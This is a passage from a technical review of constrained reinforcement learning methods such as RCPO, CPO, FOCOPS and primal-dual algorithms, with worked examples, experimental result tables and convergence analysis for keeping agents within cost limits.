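| Ramp first | 10% | 63.4 | 95 |
| Ramp last | 50% | 0.65 | 239 |

With γ = 0.99, the guiding penalty strongly favours the route that breaks the limit. If p is the probability of taking the ramp last, the average torque is 0.1 + 0.4p, so a policy is feasible only if p is at most 0.375. But the guiding penalty falls steadily as p rises, so its only minimum is at p = 1.

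If training starts at p = 0.5, the average torque is 30%, so λ rises. The larger penalty makes the actor choose the late ramp more often, which increases the average torque and makes λ rise even faster. The policy ends up near 50% torque, and λ grows without bound. If training starts at p = 0.3 with λ = 0, the policy is feasible and nothing changes.

*ACPO* (2023) warns that limiting a discounted cost leads algorithms towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. In the cart example, raising γ to 0.999 corrects the ranking. But Zhang and Ross note that problems with large discount factors are generally harder to solve, and that leading deep learning algorithms tend to break down when γ is too close to 1.

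Spooner and Savani want to limit the expected shortfall of the return below a target. This shortfall has no simple Bellman equation, so their guiding penalty is instead the discounted sum of the shortfalls at each step, which a critic can learn. The shortfall of a total is never more than the sum of the shortfalls of its parts, so the penalty is never less than the true shortfall. A policy that keeps the penalty below the limit therefore keeps the true shortfall below it.

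Summing the shortfalls at each step is cautious because a surplus at one step does not offset a shortfall at another. For example, with a target of 1 per step, rewards of 3 and −1 meet the total target of 2 exactly, ignoring discounting, but the shortfalls of 0 and 2 add up to 2.

### The Mars rover and six robots

Tessler and colleagues first tested RCPO on a simulated Mars rover that crosses a grid to reach a goal. The rover moves in the chosen direction 95% of the time and at random otherwise. Each step lowers the reward by 0.01, and hitting a rock ends the episode. Shorter paths pass more rocks. The probability of a crash had to be at most 1% in one setting and 50% in the other.

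The baseline optimised the Lagrangian directly from Monte Carlo estimates. RCPO converged faster in both settings, and its results varied less. This supports using a critic for the penalty, at least where discounting has little effect. Here, a crash at step 20 still has 0.82 times the weight of an immediate crash.

Each evaluation used 1,024 episodes. A policy with a true crash probability of 1% would crash about ten times in such a test, give or take three, so one evaluation can't reliably show whether a policy is just inside the strict limit.

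The second set of tests used six robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. To prolong the life of the motors, the average torque had to stay below 25%. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO after a million training steps with PPO at fixed penalties of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives average torque and reward, and its middle column is for the non-zero penalty that gave the highest reward within the limit.

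| Robot | No penalty | Best fixed penalty within the limit | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | none | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

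RCPO did best on Swimmer and Humanoid, where it met the limit and kept most of the reward. The results also show why fixed penalties are hard to choose, since a penalty of 0.1 gave a good policy for Ant but left HalfCheetah with no reward.

RCPO finished slightly above the limit in Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, three of the six tasks. These overshoots are small compared with the variation between runs. A penalty of 0.00001 is far too weak to matter, yet Swimmer's torque was 37.4% with it and 30.4% without it. Finishing one or two points above the limit, or one point below it, is therefore only weak evidence of whether RCPO can satisfy the constraint.

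RCPO failed most clearly on Walker2d. Without any penalty, the agent stayed within the limit, using 24.6% torque, and earned more than five times as much as RCPO. The best policy within the limit must earn at least as much as this one, so RCPO was far from optimal. The agent may have met the limit by luck, since the run with the negligible penalty used 28.4% torque. But that run still earned 3198.9, and saving a few percentage points of torque hardly justifies losing four-fifths of the reward.

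One possible explanation is that λ rises quickly and falls slowly. An agent at 35% torque raises λ 25 times as fast as an agent at 24.6% lowers it, so violations early in training can leave a penalty in place long after it is needed. The result on Ant fits this, because RCPO ended almost ten points below the limit, where λ should still have been falling.

### Why CPO was not a baseline

Tessler and colleagues considered CPO unsuitable for these tests because it limits discounted sums of costs, not averages or crash probabilities. This is not a strong reason, since RCPO's own actor learned from discounted torque, and CPO could have limited the same quantity in place of average torque. At γ = 0.99, a steady torque of 25% corresponds to a discounted total of 25. Tessler and colleagues also suggested combining the two methods, because CPO limits the same kind of discounted sum that guides RCPO.

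Zhang and Ross later showed that CPO needs only minor changes to limit a long-run average and proved a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. They point out that this contradicts what Tessler and colleagues believed. In their tests on MuJoCo robots with a limit on average speed, the modified CPO earned high rewards while enforcing the limit.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tested RCPO and CPO on seven simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of zero. RCPO earned more reward in six of the tasks. CPO had a lower average cost in all seven, though the difference was negligible in one. On a task where a car must circle within boundaries, RCPO averaged a reward of 11 and a cost of 13, while CPO averaged about 1 for each.

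These results come with two qualifications. With a limit of zero, λ can never fall, which puts RCPO at a disadvantage. The tests also used a library version of RCPO, which computes its policy steps with a more elaborate method than the original.

### Reusing old experience: RC-D4PG

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz et al., 2020) adapts RCPO to D4PG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. The adapted version, RC-D4PG, stores the reward and cost of each step separately, so it can recompute the penalised reward r − λc with the current λ, even for old experience.

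The multiplier update draws episode costs from a separate buffer. Reusing these costs reduces the need for new data, but some come from older policies, so the update may adjust λ for violations that the current policy no longer produces. D4PG also learns a deterministic policy, which cannot be optimal in problems like fast/slow, which require a random one.

Calian and colleagues focused on limits set too low for any policy to meet. In that case, RC-D4PG gives up the task in order to reduce violations. Their extension, MetaL, learns the step size of the multiplier λ during training. After each update, it measures the critic's prediction error on a separate batch of data and adjusts the step size to reduce that error. When no policy could meet the limit, the step size shrank towards zero, so λ settled and the agent kept earning reward.

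The comparison used four simulated control tasks with a maximum reward of 1,000 and a range of cost limits, some of them impossible to meet. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no constraint | 927.66 | 0.49 |
| RC-D4PG | 648.42 | 0.17 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 |
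| Fixed penalty of 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 |

MetaL halved the overshoot of unconstrained D4PG and lost less than 1% of the reward. Calian and colleagues rank it first by a score that subtracts 1,000 points for each unit of overshoot. RC-D4PG would rank above MetaL only if the penalty were roughly 4,000 points per unit.

That may be a reasonable trade-off where violations cause serious harm, and MetaL is explicitly intended for violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic. A fixed penalty of 1 matched RC-D4PG's overshoot and earned slightly more reward, so learning λ had no advantage on average over a well-chosen constant. But the right constant varied by task. For example, a penalty of 0.1 failed completely on the humanoid even when the limit was achievable.

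### A greenhouse in simulation

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used RCPO with PPO to control a simulated greenhouse growing winter lettuce. The controller set the heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide supply every half hour for 40 days. Its reward was the profit per square metre. Its cost, which was limited to 0.7, measured how far temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide were outside the ranges that suit the crop.

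The complete system had 18.65% less violation and 2.91% more profit than PPO with a fixed penalty, but it also used a different type of neural network and received the time of day as an extra input. Without these additions, RCPO reduced the violation from 0.858 to 0.695 and the profit from 3.782 to 3.543 euros, a loss of about 6%. The additions made up for this loss, but they also improved PPO's training when there was no limit, so the gain in profit doesn't show that RCPO makes a greenhouse more profitable. The gain is also smaller than the reported variation of 3.78 percentage points.

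The tests used real weather records with added noise, but the controller received perfect forecasts for the next six hours. The constraint, as Liu and colleagues write it, discounts violations by a factor of 0.98 per half-hour step. Taken literally, a violation on day ten would count less than a ten-thousandth as much as one at the start, although the crop still has a month to grow.

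## Constrained Policy Optimization: enforcing the limit at every update

RCPO's multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, which is too late for a robot arm that works beside people while it learns. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO for such agents. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) raises the same objection to fixed penalties, since a penalty that makes the final policy safe may not keep earlier ones safe. Achiam therefore recommends counting violations throughout training rather than in separate tests.

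Ideally, each CPO update would maximise J(π′) subject to J_C(π′) ≤ d, over all policies π′ close to the current policy π. But running each candidate to measure its cost would require more data and expose people to policies the method is supposed to rule out. CPO therefore predicts the cost of π′ from data collected by running π.

### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns also holds for costs:

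J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C^π(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with s from d^π′ and a from π′

This follows from adding up the old policy's cost advantages along a run of the new policy. At each step, the advantage is, on average, c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s). In the discounted sum, the value of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. This leaves the run's total discounted cost minus the old policy's value at the starting state.

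CPO replaces the new policy's states with the old policy's, which gives the predicted cost return

J_C(π) + E[A_C^π(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with s from d^π and a from π′

This average can be estimated from the old data by weighting each action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), which corrects for the actions having come from π. The prediction and its gradient are both exact at π′ = π, so the prediction is accurate for small changes to the policy.

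The earlier example with two successive states shows how the prediction error grows with the size of the update. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 if it advances in both states, and ignore discounting. A policy that advances with probability 0.1 in each state has a cost return of 0.01. If both probabilities rise to 0.12, the predicted cost return is 0.014 and the true one is 0.0144. If they rise to 0.5, the predicted cost return is 0.09 and the true one is 0.25. The old policy reached the second state in only one run out of ten, so the prediction gives too little weight to what the new policy does there.

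### How wrong the prediction can be

Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign:

ε = max over s of |E[A_C^π(s, a)]|, with a from π′

The prediction and the exact formula average the same quantity over different state distributions, so their values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) times the sum of |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| over all states s.

The next step is to limit how far apart those distributions can be. The total variation distance between two policies in a state, D_TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Each time the policies choose differently, the agent may end up in a different place and stay off the old path for the rest of the run, which lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Achiam and colleagues prove that

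Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × E[D_TV], with s from d^π

Combining the two steps gives the bound behind CPO:

J_C(π′) ≤ predicted cost return + 2γε/(1 − γ)² × E[D_TV]

The same argument gives a lower bound on the new policy's reward return. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest total variation distance in any state, which the agent cannot determine from samples. The agent can estimate the average over the old policy's states, which this bound uses instead.

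In practice, trust region methods limit a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) over the new policy's actions. It is zero when the policies agree and nearly quadratic in the policy's weights close to that point, which makes it easy to compute with. Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), relates it to the total variation distance. Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, an average KL divergence of at most δ keeps the average total variation distance at or below √(δ/2).

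For a typical δ of 0.01, this is about 0.07. In the fast/slow example, a radius of 0.01 allows the probability of choosing fast to rise from 0.3 to about 0.366 in one update.

### The exact update and the trust-region update

One way to use the bound is to maximise the corresponding lower bound on reward while keeping the whole right-hand side, prediction plus worst-case error, within the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, this exact update produces only feasible policies and never lowers the reward return. The update always has a solution, because the agent can keep its current policy.

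Guaranteeing the limit through the worst-case bound requires tiny steps. Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05, and the current policy's expected discounted cost is 5 below the limit. An update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged can then have an average KL divergence of at most 0.00005, about 1/200 of the usual trust-region radius of 0.01.

CPO drops the error term and relies on a trust region to keep the error small. At each update, it solves

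maximise E[A^π(s, a)], with s from d^π and a from π′

subject to

- predicted cost return ≤ d
- average KL divergence between π′ and π ≤ δ

Without the cost constraint, this is Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier method for ordinary reinforcement learning. With it, the error bound gives the paper's Proposition 2:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε / (1 − γ)²

This bound is measured from d, not from the previous policy's cost, so overshoots do not add up from one update to the next. A matching bound limits how far the reward return can fall. Its proof compares the new policy with leaving the current one unchanged, which is an option only if the current policy is feasible. An agent that has to get back under the limit may therefore lose more reward than the bound allows.

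The fast/slow example is a best case for CPO because nothing follows the decision, so the state distribution can't shift and the prediction is exact. A CPO learner that starts by choosing fast with probability 0.1 raises that probability to 0.145, 0.197, 0.255 and then 0.3, where it stays. The primal-dual learner found the right multiplier but kept switching between always fast and always slow. CPO settles on a policy that randomizes between the two because it imposes the limit directly on each new policy.

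### Putting numbers into Proposition 2

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess over the limit is about 1,400ε. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted cost return above 100. With a limit of 25, the bound exceeds 100 when ε is above about 0.05, so it rules out no policy.

An ε of 0.05 is small, meaning that in some state the new policy's choice of action changes the expected total cost by a twentieth of what a single costly step adds. If two actions in a state differ by 1 in expected total cost, moving 7% of the probability from the lower-cost action to the higher-cost one gives ε = 0.07, and the permitted excess is 98. The trust region allows changes of that size on average, and larger ones in individual states. The agent cannot check ε by sampling, because ε is a maximum over all states, including any missing from the data.

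The bound was even looser in the original experiments, where γ = 0.995 raised the factor from 1,400 to about 5,600. One of the tasks has eight bombs, each with a cost of 1, and a cost limit of 0.1. When ε is above 0.0014 in that task, the bound exceeds 8, the largest possible total cost.

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO to limits on the probability of a high total cost. They point out that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks too. The excess depends on the square root of δ, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 without loosening the bound requires a δ about 16 times smaller at the same ε.

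CPO won't necessarily overshoot by hundreds of units, because the bound allows for the worst case, where every changed action leads to the states with the largest cost advantage and the agent stays there. But at the settings people use, Proposition 2 can't justify trusting CPO with a real robot, so any such trust has to come from experiments.

### From thousands of weights to two multipliers

Even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO replaces it with a simpler one. Let x be the change in the network's weights, g the gradient of the reward objective and b the gradient of the predicted cost return. Let e be the current cost return minus the limit, so that e is positive when the policy is over it. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the KL divergence and measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the agent's behaviour. The simpler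 problem is to choose x so as to

maximise g·x

subject to

- e + b·x ≤ 0
- ½ x·Hx ≤ δ

The objective and the cost are now linear, and the trust region is an ellipsoid. The problem still has as many unknowns as the network has weights, but its dual has only two, a multiplier λ for the limit and a multiplier κ for the trust region. When both constraints bind, the step is

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / κ

A primal-dual method would follow the same direction, g − λb, but it carries λ over from one update to the next, while CPO computes λ anew at each update. With a single constraint, λ has an explicit formula.

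A policy with two weights shows how λ changes. Suppose that raising the first weight increases only reward, while raising the second increases reward and cost at the same rate, so g = (1, 1) and b = (0, 1). Let H be the identity matrix, and let the trust region allow steps of length up to 0.1.

| Cost return minus limit | λ | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
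| −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 1.75 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 0.12 | no solution | 0 | −0.1 |

When the cost is well below the limit, it doesn't affect the update, and the agent pursues only reward. At the limit, λ cancels exactly the part of the step that would raise the cost. Above the limit, the agent uses part of the step to lower the cost and the rest to gain reward. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) attributes CPO's tendency to oscillate around the limit partly to the constraint having no effect until the policy is close to breaking it.

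In the last row, no step within the trust region is long enough to satisfy the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (b·H⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

The ant robot's network in the original experiments has about 4,500 weights, so H has about 20 million entries and inverting it takes a lot of computation. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b using only products of H with vectors. After computing x, CPO runs a backtracking line search, which shrinks the step until the prediction and the KL divergence meet their limits. For this check, both are estimated from the same data without the linear and quadratic approximations.

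The line search is needed even in fast/slow. If the probability of choosing fast is the logistic function of a single weight, the linear approximation underestimates how quickly it rises. A step from 0.255 that aims for the limit of 0.3 reaches 0.3025. The line search halves the step, which gives a feasible 0.278.

### Cost shaping

Achiam and colleagues expected these approximations to cause constraint violations, so they added a safety margin. Their version of CPO limits a larger cost, C⁺ = C + Δ, instead of C. In their tasks, each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and Δ is the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which was 5 for the simplest agent and 20 for the others. A small network learns to predict this probability during training.

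Shaping also helps the critic learn when a cost appears only after the agent has crossed a boundary, because Δ starts to rise as the agent approaches it. However, shaping imposes a stricter limit than the user asked for, which may reduce the reward.

### What is proved, and of which algorithm

There are three versions of CPO's update, and the guarantees get weaker as the update becomes more practical.

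| Version | How it treats the cost | Proved guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact update | Limits the prediction plus its worst-case error | Every policy is feasible if the first one is |
| Trust-region update | Limits the prediction, with exact averages | Each update exceeds the limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)² |
| Sampled algorithm | Limits a linear approximation estimated from data | None |

The abstract of the CPO paper claims only near-satisfaction of the constraints. Elsewhere, the paper says that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, but this is true only of the exact update, which no one uses in practice.

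*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error in the sampled algorithm: the limited number of episodes, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. The line search can catch some of the error from the approximations and the conjugate gradient method, but not the error from limited episodes, because it tests each step on the same data that produced it. Tangri and Calliess note that the CPO paper's bounds leave out errors in estimating advantages and cost returns.

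These errors mattered in the original experiments. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to adjust how far ahead the cost-advantage estimator looked. With the setting that worked for the simplest agent, the algorithm badly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. They tried three values to find a better setting, and two worked about equally well. On a factory robot, each of those trials would have been a training run with its own constraint violations.

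Proposition 2 also doesn't cover recovery steps, because it assumes that the trust-region problem has a solution. Its bound therefore doesn't apply when the policy is so far over the limit that one update can't bring it back.

CPO also predicts a discounted cost, although many safety tasks limit the undiscounted one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the prediction with the undiscounted cost of a finite episode, in a simple task where the cost depends on an agent's position along a line. The relative error in the predicted change in cost exceeded 1.0 in places, which means that predicting no change would have been more accurate at those points. Their estimator avoids the problem by differentiating through the environment's dynamics, which requires a suitable simulator or a learned model.

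### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For the simplest agent, the circle had a radius of 15 and the strip extended 2.5 to either side of the centre. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

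The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. Each learned both tasks, except the humanoid, which was not trained on Gather. Results are averages over 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the others. Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the limits in these tasks, so the limits did restrict behaviour.

Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with a primal-dual method. They gave this baseline the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the two methods differed only in how they set λ. They tried two learning rates for λ and reported results for the better one, 0.01.

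CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of agent and task, and almost exactly on it for the point mass. The baseline usually ended up feasible but often over- or undershot the limit during training. The clearest case was Ant-Circle, where the baseline roughly satisfied the limit until the ant learned to run at about update 350. Its cost then rose sharply, because a running ant needs a much higher penalty than one that can barely move, and λ rose too slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01, an excess of 10 raises λ by only 0.1 per update.

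One remedy is to start with a high λ and let it fall. Starting at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limits but could greatly reduce its reward. Achiam and colleagues argue that this would not help in cases like Ant-Circle, because λ may have fallen by the time the agent discovers a new way of earning reward that has a higher constraint cost.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" also compares CPO with TRPO trained on fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced agents that pursued reward while incurring very high constraint costs, while a penalty of 5 produced agents that avoided those costs but never learned to earn reward. Any fixed penalty that works would have to be between 1 and 5.

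These results support CPO's way of setting λ, with some reservations. For four of the five combinations, the plots show the shaped cost C⁺, the quantity the algorithm limited. The true cost can only be lower, so the plots don't make CPO look safer than it was. In a separate test that measured the true cost, CPO without shaping stayed close to the limit, and shaping removed nearly all of the remaining error.

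The amount of data CPO needs is a bigger concern. The ant ran for 100,000 steps, or 200 full-length episodes, before each update. All of that data had to come from the current policy, so old experience or a fixed dataset could not replace it. Large batches make the cost estimates accurate, which is partly why CPO could follow the limit so closely, but a physical robot would need a long time to collect that much data.

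Ray and colleagues later found that CPO's advantage over primal-dual methods reversed on Safety Gym, a harder set of navigation tasks. Achiam credits that benchmark with revealing CPO's limits and prompting a return to multipliers that carry over between updates.

### FOCOPS: the same problem without second derivatives

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than a primal-dual version of PPO but more complex to implement. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps CPO's trust-region problem and simplifies the solution. It first ignores the network and solves the problem over all possible policies. If the current policy is feasible, the answer has a simple form:

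π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp((A^π(s, a) − λA_C^π(s, a)) / κ)

Each action's probability grows with its reward advantage and shrinks with its cost advantage. FOCOPS then uses ordinary gradient descent to train the network to approximate π*, so it needs neither H nor conjugate gradients.

Proposition 2 applies to π*, but the network only approximates π*, and there is no bound on the error this adds. FOCOPS also drops CPO's distinguishing feature, solving for the best multipliers at each update, because this would take too much computation. Instead, it fixes κ in advance and adjusts λ slightly at each update, as a primal-dual method does.

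Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with CPO and with primal-dual versions of TRPO and PPO, using 10 seeds. Two of the eight tasks were Circle tasks, one for the ant and one for the humanoid, with a cost limit of 50. The other six each set a speed limit for a different robot. The table gives the average reward and cost at the end of training for five of the eight tasks.

| Task (cost limit) | CPO | Primal-dual TRPO | FOCOPS |
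|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle (50) | 390.9, 50.0 | 416.7, 50.4 | 965.9, 49.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle (50) | 671.0, 47.9 | 697.5, 49.6 | 1106.1, 49.9 |
| Ant, speed limit (103.12) | 1406.0, 100.25 | 1585.7, 107.82 | 1830.0, 102.75 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (151.99) | 1470.8, 150.05 | 1621.59, 164.93 | 1612.2, 152.36 |
| Walker2d, speed limit (81.89) | 1040.0, 78.12 | 1153.1, 80.79 | 2485.9, 81.27 |

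FOCOPS earned the most reward in seven of the eight tasks and ended over the cost limit in two, by about 3% at most. Of the four methods, only CPO ended with an average cost at or below the limit in all eight tasks, but it earned less than half as much reward as FOCOPS in Ant-Circle and Walker2d. FOCOPS sets λ much as a primal-dual method does, so its lead over CPO suggests that errors in computing the policy step can reduce reward more than a slowly adjusting multiplier does.

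## Whether the guarantee holds for the final policy or only for an average

In the fast/slow example, CPO settles on one policy, while the primal-dual learner keeps switching. The best-known convergence theorems for primal-dual methods allow this because they bound only the average reward and cost over all the policies from training. They don't bound the reward or cost of the last iterate, the policy the algorithm holds when it stops, which is the one people usually deploy.

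### Fast in three rounds out of ten

Suppose the fast/slow learner finds the best reply in every round, the multiplier λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. Each fast round raises λ by 0.35, and each slow round lowers it by 0.15, so λ takes the values 0, 0.35, 0.70, 1.05, 0.90, 1.25, 1.10, 0.95, 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00. From the fourth round, the pattern repeats every ten rounds, and the learner goes fast in three of them, however it breaks the tie at λ = 1. The long-run averages of reward and cost are both 0.3, which is optimal, but each individual policy has a cost of either 0 or 1.

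In general, any excess of the average cost over the limit shrinks towards zero as long as λ stays bounded. If λ starts at zero, it is always at least η times the total excess so far, where η is the step size, so the average excess after T rounds is at most λ/(ηT). In the example, the average cost is 0.46 after 13 rounds and 0.302 after 1,003.

A smaller η keeps λ closer to 1 but leaves the policies at the two extremes. Taking small policy steps instead of finding the best reply doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each update moves the policy's single weight by η(1 − λ) and the multiplier by η(p − 0.3). While p is above 0.3, λ rises, and once λ passes 1, p starts to fall. But λ keeps rising until p reaches 0.3, and by then the penalty is too high, so p falls well below 0.3 before λ recovers. In the limit of very small steps, p and λ trace a closed loop around the solution instead of converging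 to it. A learner that starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 swings between about 0.08 and 0.62 forever, so its cost repeatedly reaches twice the limit. Lu and colleagues observed such oscillation when they ran a standard primal-dual method on a problem with a single decision between two actions.

### What the average-iterate theorem guarantees

The method they ran was NPG-PD, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that the length of a step reflects how much the policy's behaviour changes. For a policy stored as a table, the update multiplies each action probability by a factor that depends on its penalised advantage:

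π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(η₁(A^π(s, a) − λA_C^π(s, a)) / (1 − γ))

The multiplier follows the usual update with its own step size, and the algorithm keeps it below a cap derived from strict feasibility.

The extended paper, *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods*, gives the theorem in its sharpest form. Suppose rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, some policy has a cost return m below the limit, and the algorithm can compute advantages and cost returns exactly. After T updates with suitable step sizes,

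- the average shortfall in reward return is at most 7 / ((1 − γ)²√T), and
- the average excess over the cost limit is at most (2/m + 4m) / ((1 − γ)²√T).

The guarantee is global, meaning that the average approaches the best reward achievable within the limit. Earlier actor-critic proofs showed convergence only to a local optimum or a point with zero gradient. The bounds don't depend on the number of states or actions, but they depend heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, returns range up to 100, and guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 1 takes about five billion updates. This is a worst-case bound, so practical runs may need far fewer.

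The extended paper shows that when the algorithm estimates advantages from data, it can reach an error of ε with a number of sampled runs that grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁶ in the 2020 version. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) changed the policy update and improved the rate with exact gradients from 1/√T to log(T)/T.

The theorem averages the violations before discarding negative values, so policies under the limit offset policies over it. In the fast/slow example, seven rounds of the slow policy offset three rounds of the fast one.

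### Deploying a mixture

The theorem applies to a mixture policy, which can be deployed. This policy draws one of the T stored policies at random and follows it for the whole episode, so its expected reward and cost are exactly the averages in the theorem. Lu and colleagues point out that the user has to store every intermediate policy, and that the cost limit holds only in expectation over the draw, so the policy drawn may exceed it by a wide margin.

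How much this matters depends on the length of an episode and on how often the user repeats the draw. For a single fast/slow decision, drawing "always fast" with probability 0.3 is the same as following p = 0.3. With 100 such decisions per episode and a limit of 30 on the expected total cost, an agent that follows p = 0.3 chooses afresh each time, and its total cost is between 21 and 39 in about 95% of episodes. The mixture draws once per episode, so its total cost is 100 in 30% of episodes and zero in the rest. If a company draws only once for each of 1,000 robots, about 300 of them will exceed the limit in every episode.

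In a small problem, the user can avoid the draw by averaging the stored policies' visit frequencies and computing from them a single policy with the same returns as the mixture. This works because an average of visit frequencies always belongs to some policy. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) do this in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, using an algorithm that works with visit frequencies from the start. But the method requires a frequency for every state and action, which nobody has for a robot controlled by a neural network. Averaging the action probabilities or the networks' weights instead gives a policy with different returns.

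Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, also object to purely asymptotic theorems such as the one for RCPO. An algorithm that converges in the limit can still make arbitrarily slow progress, and can oscillate and overshoot at any finite time. They wanted a bound on the last policy after a stated number of updates.

### Entropy singles out one policy

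The switching comes from the jump in the best reply at λ = 1, which a small bonus for randomness removes. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds τH to the reward at each step, where τ is called the temperature. In fast/slow, the best reply to λ then becomes

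p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ))

This falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as λ increases, and every λ has exactly one best reply. With τ = 0.1, the best reply is p = 0.3 when λ = 1 + 0.1 × log(0.7/0.3), or about 1.085. The table shows the same dual update as before, with and without the bonus, starting from λ = 0 and using a step size of 0.5.

| Round | λ, no entropy | p, no entropy | λ, τ = 0.1 | p, τ = 0.1 |
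|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.085 | 0.30 |

With an entropy bonus, the learner can stop at round 7 and deploy the policy it has. The bonus also removes an earlier objection to primal-dual methods, because it makes the optimal multiplier λ determine a policy. Anyone who knows λ can then recover that policy by solving an unconstrained problem.

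Entropy regularisation introduces some bias. Over a discounted run with A actions, the entropy bonus can be worth up to τ log(A)/(1 − γ), so the regularised optimum may have up to that much less reward than the unregularised one. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, this is about 14 out of a possible 100. A lower temperature reduces the bias but makes the best reply change more abruptly with λ, so the multiplier needs a smaller step size. In fast/slow with τ = 0.01, the updates settle only if the step size is below about 0.095. In Lu and colleagues' analysis, the largest allowed step size is proportional to τ, which is one reason high accuracy takes so many updates.

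Many last-iterate methods also regularise the multiplier. They add (μ/2)λ² to the dual function, so each update first shrinks λ slightly:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Old errors in λ then fade instead of accumulating, but the multiplier settles where the cost return exceeds the limit by μλ. In fast/slow with τ = μ = 0.1, this happens at p = 0.404, more than a third over the limit. With μ = 0.01, it happens at p = 0.311. The smaller the error the user will accept, the smaller both τ and μ must be.

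### How fast the last policy converges

Ding and colleagues (2023) give two algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier together, with the same step size. RPG-PD regularises both the policy and the multiplier. OPG-PD has no regularisation and uses the most recent gradient to predict the next one, which damps the cycling because each update partly accounts for the other variable's next change. Similar results were already known for two-player games, but those proofs don't carry over because the return is not concave in the policy and the best constrained policy can depend on where the agent starts.

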